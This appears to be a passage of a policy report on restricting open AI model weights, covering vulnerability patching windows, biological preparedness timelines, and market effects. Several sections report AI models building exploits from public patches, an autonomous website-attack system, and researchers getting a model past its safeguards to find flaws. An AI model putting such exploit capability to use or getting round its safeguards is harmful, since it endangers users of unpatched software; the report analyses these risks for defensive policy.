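Mythos Preview made flaws easy to find, but people still had to do most of the work that followed. For each serious finding, Anthropic or an outside firm reproduced the problem, judged how bad it was, looked for an existing fix and wrote a report. Then a maintainer, often a volunteer, had to design a patch. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they couldn't keep up. They were already dealing with many poor reports that other people had written with AI.

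Errors in the findings added to the work. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated for severity, Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of the file-transfer tool curl, received five findings and confirmed one as a security flaw. Another was an ordinary bug and three were false alarms.

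Garrity also notes that the ledger listed more findings as withdrawn or duplicate than as fixed, and he takes this as a reason to doubt Anthropic's claim that over 91% of its findings are real. But the 247 withdrawn or duplicate entries are 9% of the 2,736 total, about what one would expect if the claim were true. They outnumber the fixes mainly because so few flaws had been fixed.

If maintainers kept to the pace shown on the dashboard, the more favourable count, they fixed about 23 flaws a week between late May and late August. Roughly 1,900 reported flaws would then have remained open, enough for another year and a half of work at that rate. Fixes may have sped up later as disclosure deadlines passed, but the conventional 90-day deadline took up most of the 143-day window. A maintainer who received a report on 22 May had until 20 August, about a week before the weights came out.

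More time alone would have helped less than more people able to write and check patches. In May, Anthropic said that companies using a new tool with Opus 4.7, a weaker model sold to the public, had patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. That is several times the number of open-source fixes Anthropic had recorded by late August. The companies were repairing their own code, so they didn't need to persuade volunteer maintainers, and they didn't need access to Mythos Preview.

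Attackers can search the same public code as defenders. Anthropic's ledger contains 18 flaws that maintainers had already patched before Anthropic reported them, so either someone else had found them first or other changes to the code had removed them. The longer a known flaw waits in Anthropic's queue, the more chances an attacker has to find it independently. More than 23,000 possible flaws were not yet in the ledger when Garrity counted. Only some of those would be worth an attacker's time, but neither Anthropic nor the maintainers knew which.

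### Fixed in the code is not fixed on the machine

A patch protects users only after they install it, and there are no figures in this case for how many did. One flaw Mythos Preview found was in wolfSSL, an encryption library used by billions of devices. It could have let an attacker forge the certificate a browser uses to check that it has reached a real bank. The maintainers patched the library, which would count as a success in Anthropic's totals. But the device makers still had to put the new version into their products, and many owners then had to install an update.

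Anthropic wrote in May that companies were rolling out patched software much more quickly. Its examples were larger and more frequent releases by suppliers, and it gave no data on how fast customers installed them. In the same report, Anthropic advised network operators to test and install patches faster, which implies that many were still slow.

Publishing a fix can put people who are slow to update at greater risk, because it helps attackers find the flaw. Anthropic's researchers tested this with GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of the model. They gave it public information about a recently disclosed flaw in Chrome and another known flaw, and it combined the two flaws into a working exploit. A researcher spent 20 minutes on the task, and the model's eight hours of work cost about $20 at Z.ai's prices. Mass patching just before such a model becomes public could therefore help people who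 update but temporarily increase the risk for those who don't.

### Attacks since the release

As of early November 2026, no public report appears to attribute a real attack to GLM-5.3. The nearest evidence concerns its predecessor, GLM-5.2. In June, Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security said that people on Russian-language hacking forums were discussing how easily they could get that model to help them, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). This is evidence that criminals were interested in GLM-5.2, but not that anyone used it to break into a system.

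The lack of reports is only mildly reassuring. Anthropic and OpenAI can search their logs for misuse, but Z.ai has no record of what an attacker does with the weights on his own computers. Investigators who find an exploit often can't tell whether a model wrote it, or which one. The weights had also been out for only about ten weeks, and victims may take longer than that to discover a careful intrusion.

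It is also possible that little had happened. GLM-5.3 failed in 88% of its attempts to exploit known browser flaws, and criminals who already make money from stolen passwords may not need it. Without a measure of the attacks that followed the release, nobody can estimate how much harm the 143 days prevented. The number of flaws found and fixed measures the work defenders did, which matters only to the extent that attackers would have used those flaws.

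### What a law would have changed

A ban on publishing weights would not have created this window, because Anthropic develops closed models and had no plan to publish Mythos Preview's weights. The window was therefore a lag, with no delay in the sense used earlier.

Anthropic also did more than a ban on publishing weights would require. It kept the public from using the model even through its own service, because it didn't trust its safeguards. Under such a ban, it could have sold access to everyone on 7 April. Attackers would then have looked for ways around the safeguards at once, and the benefit to defenders would have depended on how well Anthropic could detect and ban the attackers. The case is therefore better evidence about limiting access to a closed model than about limiting the publication of weights.

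The window depended on other companies as well as Anthropic. AISI saw another large jump in hacking skill that same month, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. By late June OpenAI had a specialised version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, that beat Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 on important benchmarks, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). No open equivalent appeared for months because the few companies able to build such models all kept their weights private. OpenAI and Anthropic also required organisations to register before using the models best at exploiting flaws.

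A legal ban on publishing weights could have protected the window if an American developer had matched Mythos Preview by the end of June and wanted to release its model. Without a ban, attackers would have had the weights about two months before GLM-5.3, when maintainers were only a few weeks into the flood of reports. No American company seems to have come close to doing this in 2026, so a ban would have guarded against a release that didn't happen.

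The law would also have needed a program like Glasswing. Anthropic gave its partners the model, which let them start work in April. It also paid for much of the scanning of open-source code and warned everyone else what was coming. If a government had only required that the weights stay private, attackers would have waited just as long, but most defenders would not have discovered the problem until August.

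It is hard to know how much of the defenders' work depended on early access. Axios pointed out in June that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without models like Mythos, and the security company Aisle claimed that its own AI system did better than Mythos on several tests. Aisle was advertising a product, but the 2,100 flaws that companies patched with Opus 4.7 also support the view that defenders could do much of this work without Mythos. The strongest evidence that early access mattered is Mozilla's tenfold increase between two versions of Firefox, although Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time.

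Z.ai, the holdout, could have published GLM-5.3 the day it was ready, as the usual argument assumes it would, but it waited two weeks so that security partners could test it first. This lengthened the interval by about a tenth without any American law or international agreement. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary wait with the standing limits at OpenAI and Anthropic. Two weeks is far too short for most of the repairs that maintainers still had to make, but the delay suggests that a restricting country might get some extra time by asking foreign developers to wait longer, especially if it offered to share what its own defenders had found.

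## Which defences can be built in a few months, and which cannot?

Four to nine months is long enough for a software company that controls its own updates to find serious flaws, fix them and get the fixes to most of its users. It is usually too short to replace vulnerable equipment in hospitals and factories, and too short to build most biological defences unless work on them had already begun. Defenders can use all the time before open weights are released, even if a restriction causes only a small part of that delay.

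### From a reported flaw to a repaired machine

*How to fix a bug in a fix* (Silvanovich, 2026), from Google's security research team Project Zero, divides the repair of a software flaw into stages. The supplier confirms the report and assigns it to a developer, who writes the fix. Testers check that it fixes the flaw without breaking anything else, and a partner such as a mobile network may have to approve it. The supplier then delivers the update, and users may have to restart their machines before it takes effect.

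*Speeding Up Patching* (Kelley, 2026) gives a timeline for PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws for which the stages before patch delivery took at least seven weeks. The finders reported the flaws in August 2026, and the patches came out on 21 October. Amazon had detected an attempt to exploit the flaws on 17 October, and someone leaked the details on 20 October. More attempts began about 12 hours after the leak, but none ran the attacker's code on the target.

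Installation takes longer still. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) uses Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that manages updates for organisations, as an example of fast patching. An update typically reaches 90% of enrolled computers in seven days, and a forced restart follows on day 11. Most companies are slower. The median time to patch critical flaws rose from 32 days in 2024 to 43 days in 2025, according to Verizon figures in Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026). A company that took 43 days to patch PHP2Shell would have finished on 3 December, three to four months after the original report. That just fits into the shortest window, but half of such repairs take longer than 43 days.

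Attackers used to be slow as well. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant in which 16 of 25 known flaws took a month or more to exploit. They gave Anthropic's Mythos Preview 18 fixes for Firefox's JavaScript engine, and it built working exploits for eight of the flaws, the first in just under an hour. These exploits worked against the engine alone, which is easier to attack than the full browser. The model also built eight exploits from 21 Windows fixes, for about $2,000 each, and would have finished before any computer on the Autopatch schedule received the update. The researchers work for Anthropic and were testing its own product, but Axios reports a similar case outside the laboratory, in which the security company Dream watched an attacker build an exploit nine hours after a flaw became public.

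Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* reports that in November 2026 Google described a system that attacked websites without a human involved. The system compared popular website software before and after each fix, wrote an attack, and used it on sites that had not updated. Some of its language models ran on the operator's own computers, so no AI company could have banned him from using them.

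Defenders may therefore have months to prepare before a capability spreads, but only hours or days to install a fix once it becomes public. One of the best ways to use those months is to build a system that can deliver every later fix within days.

### Epoch AI's Firefox study

Firefox is open source, so a fix often appears in its public code before users receive the release that contains it. The median wait was 19 days for the fixes from early 2026 that Xiao and colleagues studied. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned public but unreleased fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. An attacker could read files on a victim's computer if the victim just opened a web page. The Russian article *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026) adds that the model succeeded on all six releases from 17 September to 26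 October and needed 12 to 48 hours for each.

The published fixes supplied only part of each attack. Every exploit also relied on the same unpublished flaw, which the model found again each time. Mozilla fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October, after Epoch AI reported it. The six successes are therefore not independent, and the model might do much worse against a version without that flaw.

Epoch AI also spent about $100,000 trying the same thing on Chrome and failed. Anthropic had earlier succeeded against Chrome, but it started from two known flaws. Epoch AI's failure suggests that attacking a well-defended program can cost at least a hundred times as much as attacking a weaker one, although a better model might succeed.

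Mozilla had already sped up its releases before the test to about one a week, with six in less than six weeks, but a week is still much longer than the model needed. If a fix is public for 19 days before its release and an exploit takes two days to build, users are exposed for 17 days. Cutting the wait to seven days cuts the exposure to five. Mozilla would have to deliver the fix within two days to remove the exposure entirely, and users would still need time to install it.

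Suppliers can also reveal less about the bugs they fix. Mozilla ordinarily keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix ships, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). Antipov's *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* (2026) reports that Mozilla has now decided to withhold regression tests until release as well. Developers use these tests to check that an old bug has not returned, but attackers can also use them to learn how to trigger it.

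Another plan, from Mozilla, is to publish fixes for two kinds of Firefox flaw at different times, so that the published changes reveal at most half of what an attacker needs. An attacker who wants control of a computer through Firefox usually needs one flaw to run code in a web page and another to escape the sandbox, the barrier that separates the page from the rest of the machine. Mozilla announced the plan on 29 October, as Thomas notes in *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps*, but gave no start date.

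Staggering is risky if it means holding back a finished fix, because someone else may find the same flaw in the meantime. The developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, have seen this happen several times with flaws that AI tools found, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). They have decided to release fixes more often instead of saving them up. Mozilla says it doesn't want to slow its repairs either, so it will have to coordinate several development schedules to make the plan work.

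The convention of giving a supplier up to 90 days before disclosing a flaw publicly has the same weakness. The security researcher Himanshu Anand argues in The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* that the convention assumes the finder is probably the only person who knows about the flaw. A shorter deadline would be easier to meet for Mozilla than for a volunteer who already has hundreds of reports to read.

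### Cloud services, hospitals and abandoned software

A cloud provider runs the software on its own servers, so it can fix a flaw for every customer at once, but it can also break the service for all of them. A bug in a July update caused Microsoft 365 to fail for about 80% of its customers on 12 and 13 November 2026. The bug appeared only under heavier use than Microsoft had tested. Help Net Security's *December 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026) cites this failure as a reason to test patches on less important systems first, even when attackers are moving quickly.

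The number of fixes is growing as well. Hackaday reports that Microsoft fixed nearly 1,100 flaws in November and more than 5,100 in the year to that point, compared with an average of about 100 a month in 2025. But one update can contain hundreds of fixes, so the work of installing updates has probably grown more slowly. By early December, Help Net Security put the year's reported flaws 114% above the 2025 total, while the number of patches in the catalogue of Ivanti, a patching software company, was only 22% higher.

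Organisations can also choose what to patch first. Of roughly 95,000 flaws catalogued in 2026, only about 200 were on the US government's list of flaws that attackers were known to have exploited. Working from that list is sensible for a small IT team, but a flaw is added only after somebody has exploited it, so the list can't protect the first victims.

Hospitals and factories have more difficulty installing patches quickly. Xiao and colleagues point out that medical devices and industrial control systems often have fixed maintenance periods, software that only the manufacturer can change, or contracts that forbid interruptions. If a factory stops its machines for updates once a year, a four-month window has a one in three chance of including that stop, and a nine-month window a three in four chance. The manufacturer must also have finished the patch before the stop.

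Unmaintained software may never get a patch, because nobody is left to write one. In other cases, the supplier is still in business but is winding down support. Microsoft will soon move Windows Server 2016 into its Extended Security Updates programme, which customers normally pay for. A company that doesn't join has to replace the system or accept that new flaws will stay unpatched.

Organisations with machines they can't patch can still make them harder to reach. According to Axios, basic protections, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login, matter more as the time to patch shrinks. *The Last Hurdle* (fatherlinux, 2026), a blog post based on 25 to 30 conversations with customers of the software company Red Hat, reports that some private companies are considering air gaps, which disconnect important systems from all outside networks. These companies had no legal duty to do this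 and no classified work to protect. A factory can set up an air gap much faster than it can replace its machines, but staff must then carry updates in by hand, which slows down later patches.

Other cyber defences vary just as much in how long they take. A Cloud Security Alliance briefing from April 2026 sorts its advice into immediate, 45-day and 90-day steps, according to Help Net Security's *The exploit gap is closing* (2026). The steps include using AI to review new code and preparing to install many patches at once. Rewriting old software in a language that prevents common memory errors would remove whole classes of flaws, but it takes far longer. In Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, the Firefox team says it can't stop everything to rewrite decades of code.

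### Biological defences take longer

Toner suggests several ways to prepare for AI models that could help someone make a pathogen, including DNA screening, disease monitoring, stocks of protective equipment and faster vaccines. She offers only a sketch, since she isn't a biosecurity expert, and gives no timelines. Recent experience gives some idea of how long each might take.

A company that sells custom DNA to laboratories can quickly start checking whether orders match dangerous pathogens, because free software for this exists, but making every supplier check is slow. Many suppliers already do so voluntarily, but a buyer who wants to avoid the check can look for a supplier that doesn't. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 called for screening rules that were due to apply 18 months later, from 26 April 2025, and would have covered only purchases made with federal research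 money. On 5 May 2025 President Trump told officials to revise or replace the rules within 90 days, and they missed that deadline.

Disease surveillance grew at a similar pace during the Covid-19 pandemic. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention launched a national system for testing wastewater in September 2020, and by February 2022 it had more than 400 sites. Those sites tested for a virus that scientists already knew. To detect an unfamiliar one, a laboratory has to sequence all the genetic material in a sample, which costs more.

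Factories can increase the supply of protective equipment quickly if they have spare capacity. 3M doubled its output of respirators to about 100 million a month in the first few months of 2020. But the American stockpile then held only about 12 million usable N95 respirators, while officials estimated that a severe pandemic would require 3.5 billion in a year. At its new rate, 3M alone would have taken almost three years to make that many. A few months are enough to order equipment and start deliveries, but not to build a stockpile of that size.

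Vaccines take even longer. Chinese scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus on 11 January 2020, and Moderna gave its vaccine to the first trial volunteer about two months later. Britain authorised the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine on 2 December, 326 days after the genome was published. It took about another year to fully vaccinate half of the world's population. Nobody can make a vaccine for an unknown virus, so a preparation window is useful mainly for general work such as building factories, planning trials and developing treatments that work against many viruses.

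Most of these figures come from an emergency, when governments were spending very large sums. Before an outbreak, with ordinary budgets and little public pressure, the same work would probably take longer.

| Measure | Typical time | Source or precedent | Fits into 4–9 months? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release a browser fix that is already in the public code | Median 19 days in early 2026 | Xiao and colleagues | Yes |
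| Update centrally managed Windows computers | 7 days to reach 90%; forced restart on day 11 | Xiao and colleagues | Yes |
| Patch a critical flaw in a company | Median 43 days | Axios, citing Verizon | Usually |
| Start AI code review and prepare for mass patching | Up to 90 days | Help Net Security | Yes |
| Patch medical and industrial equipment | Until the next maintenance stop; sometimes years | Xiao and colleagues; Hendrycks and colleagues | Often not |
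| Rewrite old software in a safer language | Years | Mozilla | No |
| Require DNA suppliers to screen orders | 18 months from order to planned start | US rules, 2023–25 | No |
| Build a wastewater network for a known virus | 17 months to pass 400 sites | United States, 2020–22 | Only a small one |
| Stockpile respirators | A few months to double output; years to fill a large stock | 3M, 2020 | In part |
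| Develop and authorise a vaccine for a new virus | 11 months | Covid-19, 2020 | No |

### How urgent is the biological window?

If models give novices little practical help, a slow start on these defences does less harm. In the summer of 2025, researchers tested how much models help novices, and they published the results in 2026. They randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups and set them harmless tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus. One group could use the leading AI models of the time, and the other had only the internet.

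Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the whole core sequence of tasks, the trial's main outcome, compared with five of the 76 without, which was not a significant difference. With so few successes in either group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks. In cell culture, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.6 times, so AI may have lowered the chance of success or more than doubled it.

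The result is a reason to doubt that mid-2025 models made novices dangerous, and it suggests that the practical danger was further off than OpenAI's warning about Deep Research had implied. It is weaker evidence about the models of late 2026, because by April 2026 even open-weight models had caught up with the best closed model of August 2025, and closed models had improved a great deal.

The trial tested only novices, so it can't rule out that AI helps trained biologists more. A screening rule can take 18 months to prepare, so a government that waits for a trial to find a clear effect would probably act too late. The trial supports starting with cheap measures that are useful anyway, such as screening and monitoring, more than emergency spending.

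### What turns time into protection

Mozilla had several advantages over most defenders, including early access to closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI. It had been using them since February 2026, and Antipov reports that over that period it released more than seven times as many security fixes as in the same part of 2025. Mozilla says this access exposed many deep flaws before attackers had comparable tools.

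Mozilla also had a warning, because Xiao and colleagues published their results with Mythos Preview on 8 June, less than five months before Epoch AI reported similar attacks with open weights. Mozilla could act on it without anyone's permission because it controls both the browser and its release schedule. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, say that Firefox has followed a faster release cycle since September. These advantages did not protect the six releases that Epoch AI tested, but they meant Mozilla could close the unpublished flaw quickly and plan further changes.

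Few defenders have all of these advantages. A warning is useful only if it shows them what to change. A hospital learns little from hearing that a model scored well on a hacking test, but it can revise its update schedule if it knows that attackers will soon be able to exploit a flaw within a day of its fix being published. Testers therefore need to try closed models on realistic tasks and report the results in terms organisations can use.

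AISI describes the preparation window as time for defenders "with access to the most capable closed systems". Most organisations don't need that access themselves. A hospital can't rewrite the software in its infusion pumps, so it benefits more if the pump manufacturer has access. Toner adds that a newer model can help defend against attacks that use an older one, to some extent and in some cases, but somebody has to build it into the defences people use.

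Deciding who is responsible for acting is often harder than deciding who gets access. When attackers began exploiting an OpenSSH flaw in November 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA gave federal agencies three days to patch it. That deadline doesn't bind a private water company. The company may expect its equipment supplier to act, while the supplier waits for customers to ask and the regulator assumes the company is already dealing with it. A few months can easily pass this way. To use a window, a government needs to decide beforehand who must respond to a warning and give them the power to do it.

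### Who pays?

A restriction on weights costs a government little to write, but it raises no money. Someone else still has to pay for the work that makes the delay valuable.

Searching for flaws costs much less than paying people to confirm them, repair them and install the fixes. At the price of Epoch AI's test, Mozilla could check a new Firefox release every week for about $52,000 a year. Commercial suppliers can recover the cost of repairs from their customers, but volunteer maintainers usually can't. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic paid for much of the scanning of open-source code, yet most of the reported flaws were still open nearly five months later.

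The incentive to pay is weaker when the benefits go to other people. A city that detects a new virus in its wastewater also protects other cities, so each has a reason to let another pay. A stockpile looks wasteful in any year without a pandemic. The American stockpile was so low in 2020 partly because the government had never replaced most of the respirators it handed out during the 2009 flu pandemic.

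National governments are the most plausible funders of these shared defences. They could use general taxation or charge the developers of powerful closed models, who would face fewer free competitors under a restriction. Either option needs a decision separate from the restriction itself, and a government that sets its budget once a year may be unable to fund anything new within a four-month window unless it already has a reserve. A restriction with a funded programme is therefore a very different policy from one without, even if the rule on weights is identical.

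### Do short windows add up?

Many of the defences in the table take longer than nine months to build, but the window can still matter because defenders do not have to start again with each new model. Some of the work done to prepare for one model also helps against the next.

Suppose defenders get one six-month window after another, and a useful defence requires 18 months of work. If all the work carries over, they finish at the end of the third window. If a share $c$ of what they have built remains useful each time, the amount in place after window $n$ is

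$$P_n = cP_{n-1} + 6, \qquad P_0 = 0$$

If 80% of the work carries over from each window to the next, defenders complete the required 18 months' worth in the fifth window. If only 50% carries over, their total approaches 12 months' worth, so they never finish, however many windows they get. At least two thirds of the work has to carry over for them to finish. These numbers are invented, but because there is a threshold, defenders should care about how long their work stays useful as well as how fast they do it.

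A faster release system will remain almost entirely useful, since Mozilla can use it to ship fixes for any future flaw. A rule that makes DNA suppliers screen orders will too, as long as someone keeps the list of dangerous sequences up to date. Toner recommends designing defensive products so that they improve as AI does. A company with a reliable AI-based process for checking its code could then switch to a better model and keep the rest of the process.

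Fixing individual flaws gives less lasting protection. A repaired flaw normally stays repaired, but a stronger model may find many more. Mythos Preview found more than ten times as many flaws in Firefox as Opus 4.6 had found two versions earlier. New code also brings new flaws, so the search has to continue. Removing a whole class of errors would protect for longer, which is why Xiao and colleagues call safer programming languages a more durable solution than faster patching.

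Some biological defences won't help against a later threat. A vaccine for one virus may be useless against another, although the factory that made it may still be useful. Respirators expire after some years in storage. Defences against hacking do almost nothing to prepare for a model that helps with biology.

Building a defence over several windows also leaves people exposed until it is ready. If the defence takes 18 months and each window lasts six, attackers get the first capability a year before the defence is finished. Society can probably absorb that for most cybercrime, because each attack does limited damage and defenders learn from it. But the first successful engineered pandemic could kill millions of people, so the defence against it has to be ready before the first dangerous model is public. Defenders would have to start well before any model had the capability.

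## What does a restriction cost domestic firms, and who else pays?

A restriction most hurts companies that want to publish a model ahead of every foreign rival, and the businesses, researchers and defenders who would have used that model. Companies that sell access to closed models may gain. Nobody has produced a reliable estimate of the total cost. Market data show how far American open models had fallen behind Chinese ones by 2026, but not how much money a restriction would cost. Estimates of the cost of the closest precedent, the American controls on encryption in the 1990s, differed by tens of billions of dollars.

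### Who loses what

When a government stops a company from giving its weights away, the company loses the business it hoped the free download would attract, rather than sales of the weights themselves. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) gives several examples. Alibaba uses its Qwen models to bring customers to its cloud service. Moonshot's income from paid access reportedly tripled after it released Kimi K3. Nvidia, which publishes models of its own, mainly wants to sell chips.

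Publishers also lose influence, because outside developers build on whatever models are available. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked derivatives on Hugging Face, which are models made by further training an existing one. By February 2026, 69% of new derivatives started from Qwen, while Meta's share had fallen to 11% from a peak of 44% in August 2024. Sharma worries that countries will come to depend on Chinese developers for each new version, as many did on Huawei for telecoms equipment. But she thinks the dependence is shallow so far, because a ministry could retrain its system on an American model within a few months.

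A delay can hurt a developer more than its length suggests. According to Hugging Face (2026), interest in an open model peaks almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average. A developer that has to hold a model back for five months, until a foreign model matches it, won't attract the same interest when it releases.

Businesses that build on open weights lose access to cheap, adaptable models. Several companies can host the same open model, so they compete on price. In July 2026 DeepSeek charged $0.28 per million tokens for one of its models, while the cheapest outside host charged $0.18, according to Hindustan Times. A business with its own copy can also train the model on private records and keep using it after the developer stops supporting it.

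Most of these businesses could use Chinese weights instead, so their loss is only the difference between the American model they would have chosen and the Chinese one they get. Security may be a large part of that difference. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* cites a 2025 CAISI test in which DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests that used common jailbreaks, compared with 8% for American models. Agents built on DeepSeek's models were also 12 times as likely to be hijacked. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as any DeepSeek model, so publishing the weights did not make DeepSeek's models vulnerable.

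Some customers can't switch. Sharma notes that Congress ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days. If the best American open model were also unavailable, the Pentagon would have to buy closed models or use weaker American open ones.

The cost of compliance is harder to estimate. A developer has to show that its model falls outside the restriction, which means tests, legal advice and perhaps a licence. Much of that cost is the same for a university laboratory as for Google, so it takes up a larger share of the laboratory's budget. The rule could also disrupt a company's own work if it treated showing weights to a foreign employee as an export. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, say that up to 70% of technical staff at leading American AI companies were born abroad. A rule based on nationality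 would affect fewer people than that, since some will have become citizens. A rule that covered only publication would avoid the problem.

Researchers need weights to look inside a model, retrain it or check whether its safeguards survive tampering. They can study how such systems work in general using a Chinese model, but they can't use it to find the faults of a particular American model. Independent developers also do useful work with weights, such as shrinking models to run on cheaper machines. Hugging Face reports that unaffiliated developers' share of downloads rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025. Nobody seems to have estimated how much of this work a restriction would prevent.

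Companies that sell closed models are the most likely to gain, because a restriction removes free domestic competition. Their gain depends on where users go. Suppose an American open model would have had 100 business customers. If 30 of them buy a closed model instead and 70 use Chinese weights, closed developers gain 30 customers while the open model's publisher loses all 100. Some of the money the other 70 spend may also stay in the United States, since Amazon, Microsoft and smaller American companies host Chinese models.

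### Market position without a restriction

American open models lost their lead while their developers were free to publish them. Chinese models overtook them in total downloads in the summer of 2025. Chinese models also took a lasting lead on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, around 19 March 2026, according to JDN's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques* (2026). The OpenRouter figures include closed models as well as open ones.

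| Period | Measure | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 to March 2026 | Downloads of about 1,500 language models | 1.15 billion (56%) | 723 million (35%) |
| February 2025 to February 2026 | Downloads on Hugging Face | 41% | 36.5% |
| 7–13 September 2026 | OpenRouter, trillions of tokens | 61.2 (48% of all traffic) | 21.8 (17%) |
| 5–11 October 2026 | OpenRouter, trillions of tokens | 86.7 (50%) | 19.0 (11%) |
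| 16–22 November 2026 | OpenRouter, trillions of tokens | 111.2 (53%) | 19.2 (9%) |

The first row comes from Lambert and Brand and the second from the Manhattan Institute, which cites Hugging Face. The rows differ partly because Lambert and Brand count only prominent language models. Hugging Face hosts many other kinds of models, and about half of its all-time downloads are of models with no clear country of origin.

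The September figures are from Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), and the October figures are from Global Times' *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*. The November figures are from Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) and cover only the nine most used models. The earlier totals also leave much of the traffic unassigned, so both countries' true shares are probably higher.

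Price explains much of the shift. The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter* quotes an OpenRouter employee who said Chinese open models were 60–90% cheaper than American ones. The start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek, and its chief executive said this saved millions. In July, the average task in a set of tests cost $0.04 on DeepSeek's most capable model, $0.95 on Kimi K3 and $2.75 on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to Hindustan Times. DeepSeek raised its prices significantly in August, so the gap has probably narrowed.

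### Why these figures don't measure lost profit

Hugging Face counts a download whenever a person or program requests a model's files. An automated test that fetches a small model every night adds hundreds of downloads a year, while a bank that copies a large model once and runs it for thousands of employees adds one. Lambert and Brand say their other usage data show the same trend, so the direction of the trend is probably right.

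Downloads are also weak evidence about the models a restriction would cover. About three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. In February 2026, six small Qwen models got 32.9 million downloads, about as many as six competing developers got for all their models. A rule aimed at the most dangerous models would affect almost none of these small models.

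OpenRouter's figures come closer to measuring use, but they leave out model developers' own services, the large cloud platforms, consumer apps, and models that businesses run on their own machines. Developers who use OpenRouter can switch models easily, so they may be more sensitive to price than large companies with long contracts.

Token traffic also doesn't measure income. If Chinese tokens cost 80% less than American ones, the 111 trillion that customers bought in the November week cost as much as 22 trillion American tokens. The count for American models that week was 19 trillion, so the two countries' models would have earned roughly equal amounts despite a nearly sixfold difference in traffic. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (2026) found that OpenRouter's own income per token fell by about 60% as customers chose cheaper models, because the company charges a percentage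 of what they spend.

Sales can also rise while market share falls. In late November 2025, all the models on OpenRouter handled 7.18 trillion tokens a week. A year later, three American models alone handled 19.2 trillion a week.

Calculating lost profit requires knowing what customers would have bought under a different policy and what serving them would have cost. Somebody who runs a four-cent task on DeepSeek might never have paid $2.75 to run it on Fable 5, so counting every token processed by a Chinese model as a lost American sale would greatly exaggerate the loss.

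### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government limited access to a closed model, which is an indirect test of whether American restrictions drive customers to Chinese developers. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It also gave selected defenders Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards.

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national's access to both models, including those in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 pm and did not explain the security concern in detail. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone and kept its other models available.

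The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known American use of export-control powers on an AI model. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the government did not publish the order. The government lifted the controls 18 days later, on 30 June. Anthropic had first agreed to several security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) records that public access returned on 1 July.

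The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic says that several weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. The company was defending its own product, but if it is right, the order withheld a capability that attackers could already get from China.

Some people expected Chinese developers to benefit. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 within days of the order, and its shares rose by more than 30% in one day (Fortune, 2026). Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that foreign governments and businesses learned from the suspension that they can suddenly lose access to American AI. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technologist, called the suspension a "shot across the bow". Hindustan Times reports that many companies responded by examining their dependence on single suppliers and trying open models.

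*Quantitative Analysis* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on switching, using OpenRouter's daily traffic data. Anthropic's share fell from 20.7% in the week of Fable 5's release to 17.6% in the last full week of June, while Z.ai's rose to 6.7%. *Quantitative Analysis* concludes that Z.ai gained most of the share Anthropic lost.

Its own figures don't support that conclusion well. The five Chinese developers in the table together had 67.6% of traffic in the week of the release and 65.8% at the end of June, so Z.ai may have taken most of its new users from other Chinese companies. The timing doesn't fit either. Z.ai's traffic stayed below its usual level for the first three days after the order and jumped on 16 June, when the company announced GLM-5.2. A strong new model would have attracted users even if Fable 5 had remained available.

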